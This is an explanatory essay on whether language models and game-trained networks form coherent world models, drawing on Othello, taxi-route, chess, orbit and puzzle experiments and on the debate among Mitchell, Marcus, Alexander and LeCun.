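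The errors come from how the network stores its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so the activation directions for different intersections overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, another intersection's signal can become stronger, and the network may predict a turn that is legal only at the wrong intersection. Most of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar activation directions. They are more likely to cause illegal turns late in a trip when the destination is still far away, a combination that accounted for 0.1% of positions in training but 5.4% in the map test. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the interfering signals, the probability of an illegal turn fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

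They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network encoded the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, as the continuations led to situations unfamiliar to the network. Moving the destination further away, with the initial routes unchanged, cut the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. So a low score does not show, as Vafa and colleagues took it to, that a network has failed to represent two histories as the same state.

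This is strong evidence that the random-walk network contains a usable map. But Beckmann and colleagues' description of it as "highly faithful" seems generous, because the street test ranked the wrong intersection first almost a quarter of the time. The detailed analysis also covers only the best of the three networks, and even that one could not reliably track its position on a long trip. This is a serious fault in a world model that something else has to depend on.

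### How training affects coherence

Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on the original Othello networks. The network trained on random games nearly passed, scoring 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. When the researchers replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones, it completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games.

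In both Othello and taxi routes, then, random data produced a more coherent model than purposeful data. A likely reason is that good players and efficient drivers visit only a small part of the possible states, so the network sees few examples of the rest. The random datasets were also much larger, which could explain part of the difference but can't explain all of it. The noisy shortest-paths network was trained on over ten times as many routes as the shortest-paths network and had about 17 times as many parameters, yet it did no better at compression. Ordinary text is purposeful, like the championship games, but it covers far more situations than either dataset, so the Othello result doesn't show how coherent a model trained on text would be.

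For *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on chess games that were either random or played by humans and computers. They then played against the networks with a program that tries to provoke illegal moves. At each turn, the program picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. It provoked illegal moves from all 24 networks, even though those with the most training data made legal predictions at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games.

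Against networks trained with standard next-token prediction, the program forced an illegal move in 97% of games when the training data was 10 million random games, but in fewer than 40% when it was 16 million human games. The failure rate of the network trained on human games rose to 86% when the researchers began each game with 60 random legal moves, so its apparent strength depended partly on familiar positions. Random training data therefore doesn't guarantee a robust model, and a model trained on expert games can be more fragile than it appears.

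Balogh and Jelasity also report that the board decoded by a probe has little causal connection with most of the networks' predictions. When they chose moves to confuse the probe, the networks' illegal replies were usually illegal on the probe's board too, at least for networks with large training sets. The relevant information was therefore present in the network but did not determine its reply. However, Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, after which a network does almost no further computation that could use the board. The Othello interventions began several layers earlier and did change the predictions, so they are better evidence about whether the board affects them.

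Changing the training objective may help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can look back at every earlier token, so next-token prediction doesn't force it to summarise the past in a compact state. They trained networks to predict both the next token and, given that token and the current internal state, the next internal state. They prove that if a network does both perfectly, its internal state contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future, and they report more compact representations in practice.

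### Many local rules

A network can behave coherently without using a compact procedure. In 2024, researchers who reverse-engineered the Othello network trained on random games found that it seems to compute the board with a *bag of heuristics*, a large collection of narrow rules. One neuron roughly implements the rule that if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. The neuron applies this rule only to these squares. The rule is often right, because a disc placed at the edge has probably captured the line next to it. It is wrong if the move captured only discs on a diagonal, but other rules usually correct the mistake in later layers.

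Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that each make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons in three of the later layers detected about 75% of them very accurately. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a compact algorithm. This kind of network has a fixed number of layers and cannot feed the board it has computed for one move back into its early layers for the next, so it is also unclear how much more compact the computation could be.

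This is the same network that scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. Narrow rules can evidently add up to a nearly coherent model of a small world, so a network can pass the compression test without having the kind of compressed model that Mitchell's definition requires.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned Othello networks to output the full board, and the predicted boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks seemed to recover "enough of" the board to predict legal moves. This is compatible with the accurate linear probes, since a probe with 99.6% accuracy per square would still get at least one square wrong on roughly a fifth of boards.

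### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the main experiment of the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet and examined its predictions for other cases. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics from the orbits, it should have needed little further training to predict the forces accurately.

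The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to fit them. The true law is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems, one of which was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When the program was given predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions, it recovered Newton's law every time.

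*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which tokens stood for neighbouring positions, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not accumulate. With these changes, a network given 100 past positions encoded the shape of each planet's ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998), as in Kepler's description of orbits, while a network given only two encoded Newton's forces instead (0.999).

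The Kepler-style network also made better long-range predictions, so nothing in next-token training favoured a Newtonian one. This weakens the claim that such networks learn only disconnected tricks, but supports the narrower criticism that a network may learn a coherent model that suits its training task and is of little use for a related one. Kepler's ellipses, for example, cannot show how a heavier Sun would change the planets' orbits.

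Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force task to three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor, even though the models' training text contains a great deal of physics. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to infer what to calculate.

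### Tests on chat models

Most of these experiments use networks trained on a single artificial task, but in the 2024 study Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general-purpose language models on a puzzle about three people in three seats, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". A state in this puzzle is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still allow. To test compression, they gave a model two sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements, and asked after each set whether each of up to five further statements was possible. The model failed if it accepted a statement after one set of clues and rejected it after the other.

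| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats, but passed only 21% of the compression tests. This inconsistency is striking because there were only six possible arrangements to consider. However, the result is old and comes from models that wrote out only short reasoning before answering. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) suggests that written reasoning can help. It adapted the compression and distinction tests to compare which neurons are active, and concluded that transformers that write out intermediate steps recover the automaton behind simple state-tracking problems.

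The closest comparable test of newer models is harder than the seating puzzle. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged unrelated words in a line or a grid and showed each model a long sequence that revealed only which words were neighbours. They then gave examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down", without stating it, and asked the model to apply it to a new word. In open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the activations came to reflect the layout, but the models mostly failed the task. Some did much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule does not fully explain their failures.

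GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason at length before answering, did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the grid version almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so its errors came from working out the layout or using it. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The experiment also tests whether a model can build a world model from a single prompt, which is a different ability from acquiring one over months of training.

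## Mitchell, Marcus and whether text is enough for general AI

Melanie Mitchell and Gary Marcus both doubt that language models contain the kind of world model people rely on. Mitchell has changed her mind as new experiments have appeared, and she treats the question as open. Marcus thinks engineers will have to build such models into AI systems.

### Mitchell's reading of the Othello work

The first Othello results impressed some prominent researchers, including Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain. Mitchell was not impressed because she distrusted the powerful probes behind the results. She reconsidered when Neel Nanda showed that linear probes work too. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (February 2025), she writes that she and some collaborators then tried and failed to disprove Nanda's claims.

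Othello-GPT now met about half of Mitchell's definition of a world model. Editing the encoded board changed the predicted moves, so the representation was causal, and it was clearly relevant to the task. But nobody had shown that it was abstract or easy to use, and the evidence that the network relies on a bag of heuristics gave her a reason to think it was neither. If that evidence holds up, she writes, the network is less like an orrery than like Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. For example, rules about particular squares would not help on a ten-by-ten board. A board that size would be a good test of abstraction, but the test would be hard to run because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares.

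Mitchell concluded that there was still no strong evidence for abstract world models in language models. She suspects that much larger collections of heuristics may explain why these models still fail on sufficiently unfamiliar problems.

She also guesses that people form more abstract models because they have little working memory, think slowly, have limited energy and live in changing surroundings. They can't learn an enormous number of narrow rules, so they need compact models that carry over to new situations. A network with billions of parameters has far fewer such limits, and Mitchell suggests that constraining networks might push them towards abstraction. The training method of Teoh and colleagues, which encourages a network to summarise its history in a compact state, is a small step in that direction. One reader of her essay replied that birds use energy far more efficiently than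 aeroplanes, but aeroplanes have so much power to spare that it doesn't matter. That reply works only while the network's heuristics cover the situations that come up.

Mitchell has since become more impressed by what these systems can do, but she still thinks they work very differently from people. In a July podcast from Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she told the mathematician Steven Strogatz that she would never have dreamed that training on human language and images could take AI this far. She added that a chatbot can write a coherent short story and then often fail in strange ways when asked about it. Such failures are hard to reconcile with a stable model of the story's events. 蒋 reported in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026) that she also thinks "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, and that language models still make many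 mistakes about maps and physical space.

### Marcus on the decoded map

Marcus replied to Gurnee and Tegmark in October 2023, accepting their results but not their conclusion. He argued that activations can correlate with location without being a map that a system can query. Sentences about Texas often mention both Dallas and Austin, and researchers had used much simpler methods to extract rough geography from such patterns as early as 2009. The decoded map also placed a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean.

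Marcus's collaborator Ernest Davis proposed asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the ocean and one that it places correctly. If the model uses the decoded positions, its answer should contain the same error, and Davis was willing to bet at very long odds that it would not. He was right to ask whether the model uses these positions, but the error may be the probe's rather than the model's, since one weighted sum has to fit tens of thousands of places. Editing the city's encoded position, as researchers did with Othello discs, would avoid that problem.

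Davis also pointed out that the decoded longitude runs from −180 to 180 degrees and does not wrap around. Two islands on the equator, one degree either side of the 180-degree meridian, would be about 220 kilometres apart, but their longitudes would be 179 and −179, almost at opposite ends of the scale. This objection is weaker, because Gurnee and Tegmark chose longitude as the probe's target. A probe that has to output longitude will place the islands far apart even if the activations represent the Earth as a sphere.

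The blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* tried a different target. It does not mention Davis, but it bears directly on his point. Its author used the place names from Gurnee and Tegmark and trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B to predict each place's position in three dimensions. With latitude φ and longitude λ, and the Earth's radius as the unit, that position is

*x* = cos φ cos λ,  *y* = cos φ sin λ,  *z* = sin φ

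The two islands are now at (−0.9998, 0.017, 0) and (−0.9998, −0.017, 0), which are correctly close together. On places outside the training set, the average error was 535 miles in a straight line through the Earth, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin. The author had first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model could not name their country, so the average error would probably be larger with those places included.

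The globe addresses the point about longitude but not Marcus's main objection. A probe could assemble a rough globe from country and region features as easily as it could a flat map, and recovering either one would not show that the model uses it.

### Chess and the case for explicit world models

In his June 2025 essay, Marcus uses chess to argue that language models fail to learn a world model even under favourable conditions. The rules are stable, and the training data of large models almost certainly includes them, along with a great many games. A model can play the opening without tracking the board, because the same moves recur in thousands of games. But the number of possible positions grows from 20 after White's first move to billions by the middle of the game. By then, Marcus writes, language models often get lost and make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a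 queen cannot jump over a knight, but it tried to make that move in a game that a reader sent him. The French computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves after four moves in one case and six in another.

The queen example is the most revealing, because the model could state the rule but didn't apply it. But these are anecdotes about models that have since been replaced. A model that plays from a list of moves is also playing blindfold, and many people who know the rules would lose track of the pieces that way. Illegal moves also don't prove that the model has no internal board, since the taxi network had a usable map and still failed to track its position on it. Marcus himself cites Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who argue that language models can encode simple facts faithfully without decoding them faithfully. He suspects that the encoding also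 becomes less reliable as the facts grow more numerous and complex.

In June 2025, Marcus called the Othello work the only solid result he had seen and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had systematically derived a world model anywhere else. This seems too strong, even for that time. Mitchell had noted similar evidence from networks trained on chess and mazes four months earlier, and Beckmann and colleagues have since decoded much of Manhattan's street network from the taxi model.

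Marcus's broader argument is that AI systems will keep making factual errors until they have explicit world models that they can consult and update. For example, a language model described the American actor Harry Shearer as British, even though Wikipedia gives his birthplace as Los Angeles. Nobody can point to where ChatGPT stores its facts about Shearer, as they could with a database.

Marcus has held this position since. Marketplace (2025) reported in December that he wants people to program some of the world's rules into AI systems. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026) argues for *neurosymbolic* hybrids, which combine neural networks for recognising patterns with conventional programs for planning and reasoning. He cites an experiment at Tufts University on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces one at a time. A hybrid succeeded on 95%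 of attempts with three pieces, compared with 34% for the best of the robot-control networks that had no separate planner. The hybrid also succeeded on 78% of attempts with four pieces, which it had not been trained on, while the other networks never solved that version.

Marcus concedes that this hybrid was built for one purpose, and that he would prefer a system that can work out for itself what each situation requires. Building such a system is the difficult part. According to Quanta Magazine's history of world models, a program of the late 1960s called SHRDLU could answer common-sense questions about blocks on a table, but handcrafted models of this kind did not work in more realistic settings. By the late 1980s, the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks had given up on them. The planner does well on the Tower of Hanoi because its designers could write down all the rules, which nobody knows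 how to do for an ordinary kitchen. Where the rules are known, an explicit model is clearly the better tool. But this doesn't show that a language model's own network must contain an explicit board, because a model that can run code can use a chess program instead.

### Do people have world models?

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputed that ridiculous errors show a language model has no world model. He argued that people don't have clean world models either, only messy patterns of thought that approximate one when they work well. He asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT-3, and she got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%. He added that dreamers accept absurd events, and that most adults make similar mistakes when they aren't concentrating.

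Alexander suggested that the brain starts by predicting simple patterns and gradually builds more abstract ones, some of which come to resemble logic. He thought a large enough network might do the same, though he put the chance that this account was true at close to 50%.

In a footnote to *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus responded to the comparison with people by writing that general AI should do better than people where people are especially flawed, and that making arithmetic errors as people do shouldn't qualify a machine as generally intelligent. That is a good reason to want more reliable machines, but it doesn't address Alexander's point about evidence. A child who plainly has some model of the world got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, so wrong answers alone can't show that a network lacks one.

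In their exchange, Alexander gave a 60% chance that general AI would require a further paradigm shift and a 34% chance that it would involve people deliberately adding symbolic methods. Marcus gave 90% and 80%.

### What the experiments imply for a text-only path

Othello-GPT supports the text-only path, because the network learned to track the board from symbols alone. But its world was small and closed, and its ample random data left out nothing relevant. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* adds that people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, but can't sweep a floor or drive a car that way. So we can infer little from the result about tasks that symbols can't fully describe.

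The Llama-2 maps are more relevant in one way, because they come from a model trained on ordinary text, but they capture only static facts. To plan a journey, a system also has to work out what will happen if a bridge closes, and a probe for latitude can't test that ability.

In the taxi study, a network that almost always chose a legal turn could still fail after a single detour. This is a reason to doubt that better prediction will automatically bring a better world model, as supporters of the text-only path may hope.

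How far this warning applies to language models depends partly on whether human writing is more like random play or expert play. It resembles expert play in what it omits, since writers rarely mention that a cup stayed where someone put it, just as good players rarely make pointless moves. But unlike a list of moves, text also contains beginners' mistakes, other people's corrections, stories about impossible events, and textbooks that state the rules. Writing about everyday physical life is probably closer to expert play than writing about mathematics or programming, where authors often spell out the rules and steps.

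Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks text leaves out too much. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers language models a dead end. His company AMI Labs is designing systems that learn about the world by observing it, according to Fortune (2026). He describes reasoning as a search through an abstract world model, and he told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models don't have one.

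A December 2025 study by Li, Wang and colleagues suggests that the kind of text matters as much as the limits of text itself. They had language models act as a simulated world. A model might be given a description of a room and an action, such as opening a drawer, and have to predict the simulator's reply. They tested existing models with and without three worked examples, and trained smaller ones on tens of thousands of recorded sessions. The figures below give the share of predictions that matched the simulator's reply exactly.

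| Simulated world | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| Online shopping | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |

Some of the early failures probably reflect unfamiliar wording, since only exact matches counted. The researchers also tested longer sequences by letting AI agents act inside the worlds that the trained Qwen model simulated, then replaying the same actions in the original simulators. In the first three worlds, the replayed actions succeeded 91% to 96% as often as agents that worked in the original simulators from the start. In the online shop the figure was only 67%, mainly because the model could not predict the varied search results. When the researchers supplied real search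 results at the start, the figure for one agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

They also compared equal amounts of narrow and varied training data, whereas the Othello and taxi comparisons did not keep the amount fixed. One model learned the science world from 4,000 sessions by GPT-4o, and another from 1,000 sessions by each of four agents. For four agents that neither model had seen, the average success ratio was 0.83 with the narrow data and 0.91 with the varied data, so variety seems to help even without more data. The ratio for the weakest agent rose from 0.49 to 0.81, but that agent succeeded so rarely that its ratio is unreliable.

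All of this training data was text, so text can teach a model how a simple world changes. But the data paired every action with its result, which people's writing rarely does. Zhu (2026) similarly concludes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that ordinary language training can give a model implicit knowledge of what actions do, but doesn't guarantee reliable predictions over long sequences or after unfamiliar interventions. Further training on records of interaction can improve those predictions. If AI agents have to generate these records by acting in software or the physical world, the system is no longer learning only from what people have written, though the data may still be text.

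### What AI progress in 2026 adds

In his 2025 essay, Marcus wrote that language models do everything through mimicry. That is hard to reconcile with AI's mathematical results in 2026, because a system can't copy a proof that nobody has written yet. In the Quanta Magazine podcast, Strogatz described how an AI model solved the unit distance problem, Paul Erdős's long-standing question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The solution combined two areas of mathematics in a way that people had not really tried. By December 2026, AI systems had also solved several much more famous open problems.

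Mitchell agreed that successfully combining two unexpected ideas is creative, but she wanted to know how many wrong paths the model had tried and how it recognised the right one. She also doubts that we can infer much about other fields from the result. She pointed out that the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion didn't necessarily lead to advances outside chess. The comparison is limited because Deep Blue could only play chess, while today's language models can also write essays and computer programs. But mathematics does suit them unusually well, because people have written down a large part of it and a computer can often check whether an answer is right.

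These achievements show that systems built around language models can do much more than many sceptics expected, but not how much text prediction alone can do. As Zhu describes, developers follow next-token training with fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. Many systems also use tools, and often learn from images as well as text. Any of these could have supplied something that human writing lacks. Reinforcement learning, for instance, trains a model on the results of its own attempts.

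In 2022, Marcus promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if a future GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could follow whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters. The leading systems of 2026 use other methods as well as greater scale, so their success doesn't test his prediction. The use of those methods also doesn't prove that text prediction would have stalled without them.
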